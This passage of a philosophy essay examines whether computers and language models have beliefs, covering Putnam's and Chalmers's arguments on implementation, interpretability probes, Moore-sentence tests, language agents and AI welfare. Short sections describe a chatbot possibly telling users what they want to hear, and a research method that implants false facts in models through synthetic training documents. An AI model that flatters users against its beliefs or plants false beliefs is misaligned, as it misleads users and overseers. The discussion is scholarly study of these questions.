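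Putnam accepted that a rock can't run every program with inputs and outputs, because it doesn't produce the right outputs. But he argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs runs *every* program that has them. Chalmers compares two programs to show how strange this is. The first answers 0 to every number. The second checks whether the number is prime, then answers 0 either way. Both behave the same, so on Putnam's view a machine that runs the first also runs the second. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, because what happens inside a machine wouldn't affect which program it runs.

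Putnam's construction again fails for transitions that didn't occur, but Chalmers found that a machine with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs would succeed even for these. Each possible series of inputs leaves the machine in a different state, so we can match each state to the one the laborious program would be in after the same inputs. This match always holds, although the machine never tests a number. By the same method, Block's machine, which looks up its replies, might count as running a thoughtful speaker's program.

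Chalmers's solution was to replace the single states in a program's description with lists of components, [*S*¹, *S*², ..., *S*ⁿ], and a rule for how each component depends on the others and on the inputs. To run such a program, a machine must have a separate physical part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the rule requires, in every combination. For example, Shoham's airline program has separate entries for the seats left on flights 293 and 354. An engineer can change one without changing the other, and the program will then treat each flight according to its entry. McCarthy's account of counterfactuals relied on the same kind of structure.

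Very few objects have the parts that a complicated program requires. In principle, one can still cheat by having every part record the previous states of all the parts. But with three parts, each record becomes at least three times as long at every step. After 100 steps it is at least 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the machine is soon larger than the known universe.

### What Chalmers's reply leaves open

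Chalmers thought that the giant machine, even if it could be built, would lack the right causes and effects. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition of the program, but left the details to others. He also worried that his condition of separate parts was too strict. A computer that uses virtual memory moves data to wherever there is free space, so the number of seats on flight 293 may have no fixed place of its own.

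Some philosophers reject the appeal to what would have happened. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open system goes through the series of states that an automaton goes through on one run. Chalmers could accept this, since he denies only that going through the series is enough. But he mentions a related difficulty raised by Tim Maudlin. Suppose we block a connection in a part of the brain that is currently inactive. This changes what the brain would do in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it could change what the person is feeling now.

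That is a serious problem for a theory of feelings, but a much smaller one for a theory of belief. Maria's belief that the bakery is shut consists partly in what she would do if somebody asked her for bread. If the belief could no longer affect anything she says, does or concludes, we could reasonably doubt that she still had it.

Searle had anticipated a reply like Chalmers's. He thought we could probably avoid the result about the wall by adding causal conditions to the definition of a computer, but said this wouldn't help, because computational states would still depend on an outside interpretation. His argument is much less convincing once the definition includes those conditions. People chose what "runs WordStar" means, as they chose what "carburettor" means, but whether a wall meets the definition depends on what its parts would do. Chalmers agreed that observers can choose *which*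 program to mention, since most objects run several, but their choice doesn't make a description correct.

However, Chalmers's conditions don't rule out the interpretation on which the thermostat wants the wrong temperature. That interpretation and McCarthy's ascribe the same number of states to the thermostat, with the same transitions, inputs and outputs. They differ only in what they take the states to be about. So even if there is a definite answer to which program a machine runs, it may not determine what the machine believes.

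In Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*|

A further proposed condition is that a system computes only if some of its states represent things. This rules out hurricanes and Putnam's rock, which represent nothing. But anyone who accepts the condition can't then use computation to explain how states come to represent things. That explanation needs something else, such as the causal connections Fodor described or the history of learning Dretske required.

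### How much choice each view can allow

Shoham can accept several descriptions of one machine, because he made being an agent depend on how someone chooses to view it. He also requires a description to be useful, which excludes the worst ones. An engineer who accepted the rival account of the thermostat would conclude that its sensor was faulty and replace it, and the new one would seem to have the same fault. The rock is no more useful, because we have to know what a thermostat will do next before we can label the rock's next state. But if two people find two different descriptions useful, Shoham has no reason to say that only one of them is right.

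Dennett would exclude the rival thermostat because he ascribes the beliefs a system ought to have, which are mostly true. He would exclude the rock because the list that matches its states to a program grows with every minute, so the description is never shorter than the facts it describes. McCarthy made the same point about Searle's suggestion that someone could read a Chinese conversation as a stock-market prediction. A language in which the conversation has that meaning is possible, but its rules would almost certainly be as long as the conversation.

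Dennett and McCarthy disagree about what remains uncertain once we exclude such cases. For Dennett, it can include something very important, as his example of Ella showed. McCarthy expected only minor details to remain uncertain in any reasonably elaborate robot. He admitted in his draft letter that nobody could yet test this on a machine that holds a sensible general conversation, because no such machine existed in 1990.

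A realist functionalist has the most trouble if we can give a machine any beliefs we like, because she says that its beliefs don't depend on anyone's choice. She needs conditions like Chalmers's to establish which states a machine has, and further conditions to establish what they are about. For the thermostat, she can say that being normally caused by cold rooms is part of the role of the belief that a room is cold. The rival ascription is then wrong because of how the sensor works, whether or not anybody finds that ascription useful.

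She can adopt McCarthy's rule instead of Lewis's and keep whatever all the good interpretations have in common, so she doesn't have to show that exactly one set of beliefs fits. In both solutions to the French cryptogram, the prisoner said nothing. We can be sure of that even if the message doesn't determine whether he is dead or strong.

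## Whether language models meet the conditions for belief

Many people now talk every day to chatbots, a kind of machine McCarthy didn't have in 1990, and ascribe beliefs to them as readily as to web servers. Suppose a chatbot tells Maria that the bakery on Mill Street is shut on Mondays. She goes on Monday anyway, finds it open, and says the chatbot was mistaken. Whether it really held a false belief depends on what belief requires. The main theories differ, but four conditions come up repeatedly: a believer has internal states that track facts, its beliefs fit together, it acts on them, and they don't change without reason.

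### The model, the character and the conversation

A chatbot relies on a *language model*, a program that predicts how a text continues. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the model converts each word into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. Each layer updates a word's list using the lists for that word and the words before it. In "The cat sat on the", the numbers for "sat" might come to show that the cat did the sitting. The model gives every possible next word a probability, high for "mat" and low for "aardvark". The chatbot picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

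Engineers train the model by adjusting its *weights*, the stored numbers that govern these calculations, until it predicts existing texts well. They then adjust the weights further so that the model's answers get high ratings. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The model's *activations* are the numbers it calculates for a particular text, and they change with each new text.

It isn't obvious which part of a language model system would hold the beliefs. The network is one candidate, but the same network can write lines for an astronomer and for someone who thinks the earth is flat. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes such systems as playing a whole range of characters at once, so perhaps a character has the beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies this, arguing that several models may take part in producing one character, so the character could not have a single lasting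 mind. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against the view that characters are only projections in the user's mind.

Chalmers suggests a third candidate in the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity with an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even if it runs on computers around the world.

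The choice affects what counts as an inconsistency. If a chatbot tells Maria that the bakery is shut and tells her neighbour that it is open, the network has produced contradictory answers, but neither conversation contains a contradiction.

### Internal states that track facts

The best-known evidence comes from a model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on the board game Othello. They gave it lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", but not the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves. It predicted them equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games.

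Li and colleagues then trained a separate program, called a *probe*, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probe's error rate was 1.7 per cent, or about one wrong square per board.

This does not yet show that the model used the information. The activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. So the researchers edited the activations to change what they seemed to represent about a square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the moves it now predicted were illegal in the actual game. An engineer gets the same kind of evidence by correcting the outdated quota in a time-sharing system.

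Othello is a limited test, because its rules resemble a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. Later researchers also found that the model relied partly on a collection of rules of thumb. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers, step by step. They looked for *features*, patterns of activation that seem to stand for a concept, and found that many of the same features became active whether the text was in English, French or Chinese.

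Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model combined facts it had stored separately. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". It answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California. The model seems to put representations together to reach a conclusion, which is close to what Fodor required of a believer.

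However, researchers using this method trace the steps in a simplified replacement for the model, as Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. The replacement imitates parts of the original, so the tracing is only as reliable as the imitation.

Even so, a system can represent Texas without believing anything about it. Researchers have therefore looked in the activations for something that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe to do this, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that it failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2024) then reported a clearer separation in larger models, and could change how a model treated a statement by altering the activations. Bürger and colleagues found two components, one that tracks truth in general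 and another that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

A simplified example shows why the probe could fail. Suppose the activations for a sentence include two numbers, *g* and *p*. The number *g* is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The number *p* is the same as *g* for affirmative sentences and the opposite for negative ones. If the bakery is in fact shut, we get:

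| Sentence | True? | *g* | *p* | *g* + *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery is shut | Yes | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| The bakery is open | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The bakery is not open | Yes | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The bakery is not shut | No | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell *g* from *p*. If it relies on *p*, it will be wrong about every negative sentence, and if it adds the two numbers, it will have no information about them. A probe may therefore fail on a model that does track truth, because its designers chose their examples badly.

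Friedman and Duede point out that even a successful probe may have detected a property other than truth that true statements usually share, such as being widely believed by experts. To distinguish truth from expert belief, researchers need false statements that experts believe, and nobody has a reliable list of those.

### Answers that fit together

McCarthy wanted a machine's beliefs to be consistent and to include their obvious consequences. One recent experiment examined whether models are consistent about belief itself, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. He observed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing. Someone who says it presents herself as believing that it is raining, and then denies that she does.

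Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed". They turned each statement into a sensible sentence by adding "but that's okay", a contradiction by adding "but it isn't", and a Moore sentence by adding "but I don't believe that". They asked the models whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying each one. Overall, the models accepted the sensible sentences most often, the Moore sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

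The models also distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud. In one version, Robin's teacher had asked her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. In this version, the models' acceptance of "but I don't believe that" rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when they reasoned before answering. Their acceptance of the sensible sentences rose by only 15 and 6 points, respectively.

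Zheng and colleagues then compared each model as a speaker with the same model as a listener. They asked which sentences it could say in various situations, and separately which situations someone might be in if she said each sentence. In one situation, the evidence shows that the gate is closed, but the speaker still believes that it is open. As speakers, the models would say only that the gate is not closed. As listeners, they answered that someone who says "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that" might be in this situation, even though they would not say that sentence there themselves.

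Reasoning before answering made such mismatches more frequent. In their written reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89 per cent of the time, which may explain the increase. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were not working out what a speaker must believe.

This is a good reason to be cautious about ascribing beliefs about beliefs to these models. It is weaker evidence about simpler beliefs, because a model could fail the test and still have a consistent set of beliefs about gates. When people speak, they don't always follow the rules they apply to others either.

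A more basic failure is that models sometimes miss obvious consequences of what they have learned. If Maria learns that the owner of the bakery is Ann Price, she can also say who Ann Price is. Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to learn that B is A. In the same year, Vafa and colleagues studied models that performed well at games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that their internal representations of these tasks varied in coherence.

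McCarthy would not have denied on these grounds that the models have beliefs, since he allowed for contradictory beliefs and required only that a believer also believe the sufficiently obvious consequences of its beliefs. But this does affect which beliefs we should ascribe. A model that can answer the question about the bakery but not the one about Ann Price has something narrower than Maria's belief, and we would mislead people if we reported both in the same words.

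### From representing to acting

On Robert Stalnaker's account, belief and desire are dispositions to act, so a system that represented the world accurately but never pursued anything would have no beliefs. A language model on its own only produces text, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't regard this as a serious obstacle to having beliefs, because we can imagine a person who acts only through text and still has beliefs and desires. Some models also control robots. One such system could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up when someone asked for it.

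It is harder to tell whether models act as though they have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the recipient. A later version tended to ask for less as the recipient if it had first made offers. The models may have learned something about the other player's position. But earlier talk of offers and refusals also changes which words are likely to come next, so the result is only weak evidence of strategy.

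Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku provides better evidence that an internal state can guide several steps of behaviour. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyming words became active before it wrote the line that would end with one of them. The model could choose the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. This state resembles an intention more than a belief, though it does only part of what an intention should do.

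In a July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues asked more generally which representations a model can report and use. They identified a set that resembles the small part of our brain activity that we can put into words and reason with. They measured how each activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that these representations lie in a band of intermediate layers.

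Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares some of a language model's internal representations with thoughts that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning, unlike the processing that adjusts their posture. This comparison is relevant to belief even if we leave consciousness aside. Maria's belief that the bakery is shut can affect what she says, where she walks and what she concludes about the baker. If a model's representation is also available for many purposes, it fills more of the role of a belief than one that affects a single process.

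But having a concept is different from having a belief. If a model has the concepts "bakery" and "shut" ready for use, it might believe that the bakery is shut, doubt it, or be considering the idea because somebody asked.

Programs that write software show the most sustained behaviour. They divide a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails, often following a plan they have written down. Goldstein and Levinstein say that an interpretationist would naturally describe this in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to do what the user asked, and an intention to follow the plan. They give three reasons for caution:

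- The program's goals come from the user's instructions.
- Each session typically starts without any memory of the last one, so the program does not build up lasting beliefs.
- Training may produce a patchwork of tendencies that respond to the wording of a request, with no unified set of goals behind them.

The first reason seems weak, since an employee can want to finish a task that her manager chose. Memory loss doesn't rule out belief either, because someone who can't form new memories may still believe that the tea in front of him is hot. The patchwork is a more serious problem. If a program's behaviour varies with details unrelated to its supposed goal, knowing the goal won't help us predict what it does. In Everitt and colleagues' tests, most models did not fully use their abilities to achieve a goal, which is another reason for doubt.

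Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that the evidence for robust dispositions to act is inconclusive.

### Beliefs that last

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs. Shanahan and others point out that a small change in a question can produce a very different answer. If a chatbot answers "no" to "Is the bakery open?" but "yes" to "The bakery's open today, isn't it?", it is hard to say what the chatbot believes.

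One could respond that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent that plays chess with Maria on Tuesday then need not share any interests with one that wrote her a poem on Monday. This fits Chalmers's suggestion about what we talk to when we use a language model. It also makes stability much easier to achieve, because a belief has to last only as long as the conversation. Even that much stability isn't guaranteed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy can decline during long conversations.

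Goldstein and Levinstein's other suggestion is that the beliefs are stable and the model doesn't always say what it believes. Perhaps it tells Maria what she seems to want to hear because it wants to please her. But we could explain almost any answer this way, just as we could defend ascribing a strange belief to a thermostat by saying that it wants the wrong temperature. To test the suggestion, we need evidence of the model's beliefs other than its answer. For example, we could check whether its internal representation of the bakery stays the same when the answer changes.

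A different worry is that a model's beliefs may be too stable. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a person has a belief only if she can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change after training, so it may seem unable to revise its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can learn from what it reads during a conversation. If Maria tells a chatbot that the bakery has moved to Hill Street, her message changes its activations, so it can take the move into account in later answers.

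Philosophers distinguish beliefs active at the moment from those we hold even while asleep. In a language model, the activations would contain the active beliefs and the weights would store the others. The chatbot can revise its active belief about the bakery without changing the stored one, so it may send Maria to Mill Street again in a new conversation.

Engineers can also change the stored belief by training the model further. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines a method that implants false facts in a model by training it on artificial documents that treat them as true. To find out what makes the method work, the researchers started with documents that contradicted the background story, stated the false fact only vaguely, or contained obvious signs that they were artificial, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". They then had Claude correct different faults. Making the documents agree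 with the background story and state the fact directly mattered more than making them look realistic. The apparent credibility of their sources also had little effect.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks beliefs should respond to evidence. Someone who reads the same claim in fifty documents should be less convinced if all fifty are obvious fakes. The agents in AGENT-0 had a similar fault, because they accepted whatever anyone told them. But people also come to believe things through repetition, and we usually call these beliefs poorly founded rather than deny that they are beliefs.

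### Agents that write their beliefs down

Some programs, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call *language agents*, avoid part of the problem of memory by keeping written records. A language agent stores its observations, beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences, and uses a language model to decide from these what to do. AGENT-0 also had a list of beliefs, but it applied fixed rules to simple formulas, whereas a language agent can work with almost anything that people can write in English.

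Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues (2023) filled with such agents. Each agent starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the agent observes as it moves around the town. The language model rates each memory's importance, picks out those that matter at the moment and draws general conclusions from them. It then writes a plan for the day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens.

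One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what they would like to do, and used their suggestions. Without mentioning the party, we would have trouble explaining what these conversations had in common.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents can have beliefs and desires according to almost all the theories they consider. For theories that define attitudes through dispositions to act, the agent acts in ways that would make the party a success if its beliefs were true. For interpretationists, the goal makes sense of a long series of the agent's actions. The agent also has sentences with definite contents that affect what it does, which is the kind of thing representationalists look for.

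The clearest exception is Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as to act and reason. If language agents aren't conscious, they are borderline cases of believers on his view. Another exception is the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it.

The written record makes a language agent's beliefs easy to find, but containing sentences isn't enough for having beliefs, since a diary contains sentences too. "The party is at five" can be the agent's belief only because the language model uses it to determine what the agent should do at half past four. If the model ignored the sentence, the agent would no longer have the belief, even with the sentence still in the file. Whether language agents have beliefs therefore still depends on whether models use their information reliably.

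### What would follow for welfare

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also conclude that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, which is what someone has when her life goes well for her. On one leading theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. If a language agent really wants to hold a party, it would therefore be better off if the party took place. They apply the same method to other theories of wellbeing. They don't claim to have proved their conclusion, but they think our uncertainty should change how we treat such systems.

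Their argument requires realism about attitudes, or something close to it. If "the agent wants a party" were only a convenient way to predict the agent's movements, cancelling the party would not seem to harm anyone.

The main reply is that nothing can be good or bad for a system that has no conscious experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think wellbeing doesn't require consciousness, but Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that their position has implications even harder to accept than those they object to in the opposing view. He concludes that we should still require consciousness, or more precisely sentience, for wellbeing. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) objects instead that the leading versions of the theories Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss don't imply that current systems have wellbeing.

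Veit's conclusion is compatible with language agents having beliefs. An agent might believe that the party is at five and want people to come, yet have nothing at stake if nobody does.

### How much interpretationism allows

Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs by what it does, so they don't need to find a part of the network that corresponds to each belief, or to show that the system is conscious. This makes their conditions for belief among the easiest for a language model to meet, provided its behaviour is orderly enough.

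The theory also affects whether a model's words mean anything. Some philosophers compare language models with libraries, whose books have meaning because of the people who wrote them. If that is right, a model could produce meaningful sentences without having any attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Lederman and Mahowald (2024) disagree, because they think some of a model's output can be meaningful only if the model is a genuine speaker. A name that a model has just invented is difficult for the library view, because no earlier author gave it a meaning. An interpretationist could say that the model intends the name to refer to a certain thing, if ascribing this intention makes the best sense of what the model writes.

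DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks interpretationism ascribes mental states too freely. He denies that a robot vacuum cleaner really wants to survey the flat and remove the dust, even though saying so might explain what it does. He has the same worry about saying that a language model knows something, because the model may be drawing on an enormous store of training data in a way quite unlike human knowledge, and the word "knows" hides that difference.

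DeVita proposes neutral terms instead. A system is in a *K-state*, his counterpart to knowing, when it takes a query, retrieves the relevant information from its store and produces an answer. A *B-state*, the counterpart to believing, is the same except that the answer comes with an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. In a *D-state*, the counterpart to desiring, the system ranks possible outputs by how well they serve a goal and produces the best one.

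These terms avoid the associations of the ordinary words, but they don't solve the problem of ascribing too much. A railway enquiry service that looks up the time of the next train is in a K-state, and so is a language agent that works out when to leave for a party by combining several things it has read. Using the same term for both leaves open what else the agent can do with its information, which is what people disagree about when they ask whether it has beliefs.

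Dennett has a partial answer to the vacuum cleaner example. If a simple mechanism explains everything the vacuum cleaner does, we gain nothing by treating it as a rational agent, so he needn't ascribe beliefs to it.

### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to identify a system's propositional attitudes from its internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. He argues that identifying which concepts are active in a model, as much existing research does, isn't enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the content. A model that represents members of some group as unsuccessful might believe that they are, want them to be, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

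His long-term aim is what he calls *thought logging*, a continuous record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A log for Maria's chatbot might show that it was 90 per cent confident that the bakery was shut, wanted to help her find bread, and intended to suggest the supermarket. If the chatbot then told her that the bakery was open, the log would show that it didn't believe what it said.

Chalmers connects this project with Lewis's question of how the physical facts about Karl determine his beliefs. Davidson had asked a similar question but allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers with access to a language model can record every activation. They are much closer to the position Lewis imagined, though they still need a theory for inferring attitudes from activations.

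Chalmers expects researchers to refine the familiar categories, and he doesn't insist that a log contain beliefs in the ordinary sense. He introduces *generalized propositional attitudes*, which needn't belong to a mind. A thermostat has these if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This is almost exactly the richer of McCarthy's two descriptions of his thermostat. But McCarthy called these states beliefs, while Chalmers avoids the dispute by using a broader term.

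### Quasi-belief

Chalmers's other proposal defines *quasi-belief* in terms of behaviour. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. The interpretation has to make sense of what the system does and help us predict its behaviour accurately in a wide range of cases. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that this is exactly how interpretationists define belief, but Chalmers is defining a new term and makes no claim about what belief really is.

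Describing a model as having quasi-desires lets people discuss what it will do without first agreeing on whether it has a mind. In Congdon's example, Claude seemed to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. Someone who denies that Claude wants anything can still use this description to decide whether to give it access to an email account.

Chalmers accepts that models may be too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, but he thinks current models are generally consistent enough to have a great many.

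Quasi-belief resembles McCarthy's test of legitimacy, which allows us to ascribe a belief to a machine if the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Both let us describe machines in familiar terms before we have a complete theory of the mind. But McCarthy's test lets us use the word "belief" itself. He thought the warning on the electric blanket didn't need the quotation marks around "think". Chalmers keeps the prefix "quasi-", which serves much the same purpose as those quotation marks.

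The two tests can also give different results. Suppose Maria and a chatbot both learn that the bakery has moved to Hill Street, and both use this information to answer questions for the next ten minutes. The chatbot has a quasi-belief about the move. But if we say that Maria believes it, we also expect her to remember it tomorrow, whereas the chatbot may have no record of it in its next conversation. We therefore learn less from being told that the chatbot believes it, so it is less clear that the ascription is legitimate. We could fix this by saying that the chatbot believes it *for now*.

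Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a vast list, would have as many quasi-beliefs as the person it imitates, at least in conversation, because quasi-beliefs depend only on behaviour. McCarthy could treat it differently, since he also considered a machine's internal states.

DeVita complains that quasi-beliefs are hollow because they explain behaviour in psychological terms while leaving out whatever produces it. A model might have rich internal states that nobody discovers because the quasi-beliefs predict its answers well enough. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on quasi-beliefs alone, but not of Chalmers, who separately proposes that researchers look inside the model.

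### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of machine belief to become easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. Friedman and Duede reply that researchers can't tell which of these states are beliefs without studying behaviour in many settings.

Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is telling the truth, and plan her questions on that basis, without believing him. Like a belief, her acceptance guides what she does, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly consistent. But she would drop it if she were deciding whether to lend him money. What we accept depends on what is at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts.

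If a probe finds a representation of "the bakery is shut", we still can't tell which of these it has found. We would have to see what happens to the representation and the model's behaviour as the evidence and the stakes change.

Friedman and Duede also warn that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In later work on the Othello model, researchers got very different results when they classified the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both descriptions of the board are correct, so they could not have worked out from the board alone which one the model used.

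Functionalists should accept most of this, since for them a pattern of activation counts as a belief only because of what it does. But we also can't tell from behaviour alone whether a chatbot that changes its answer has changed its mind or is trying to please. The Othello experiment was convincing because the researchers combined both kinds of evidence by changing an internal state and then checking the model's moves.

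Researchers could apply the same method to the bakery. They would look for the state that seems to represent the bakery as shut, alter it, and check whether the chatbot's advice about bread, its directions and a message it drafts to a friend all change to match. Then, without altering the state directly, they would give the chatbot good evidence that the bakery is open, and afterwards make the consequences of a mistake much worse. If the state changes with the evidence but not with the consequences, it behaves like a belief. If the worse consequences alone change it, the chatbot is more like the lawyer.
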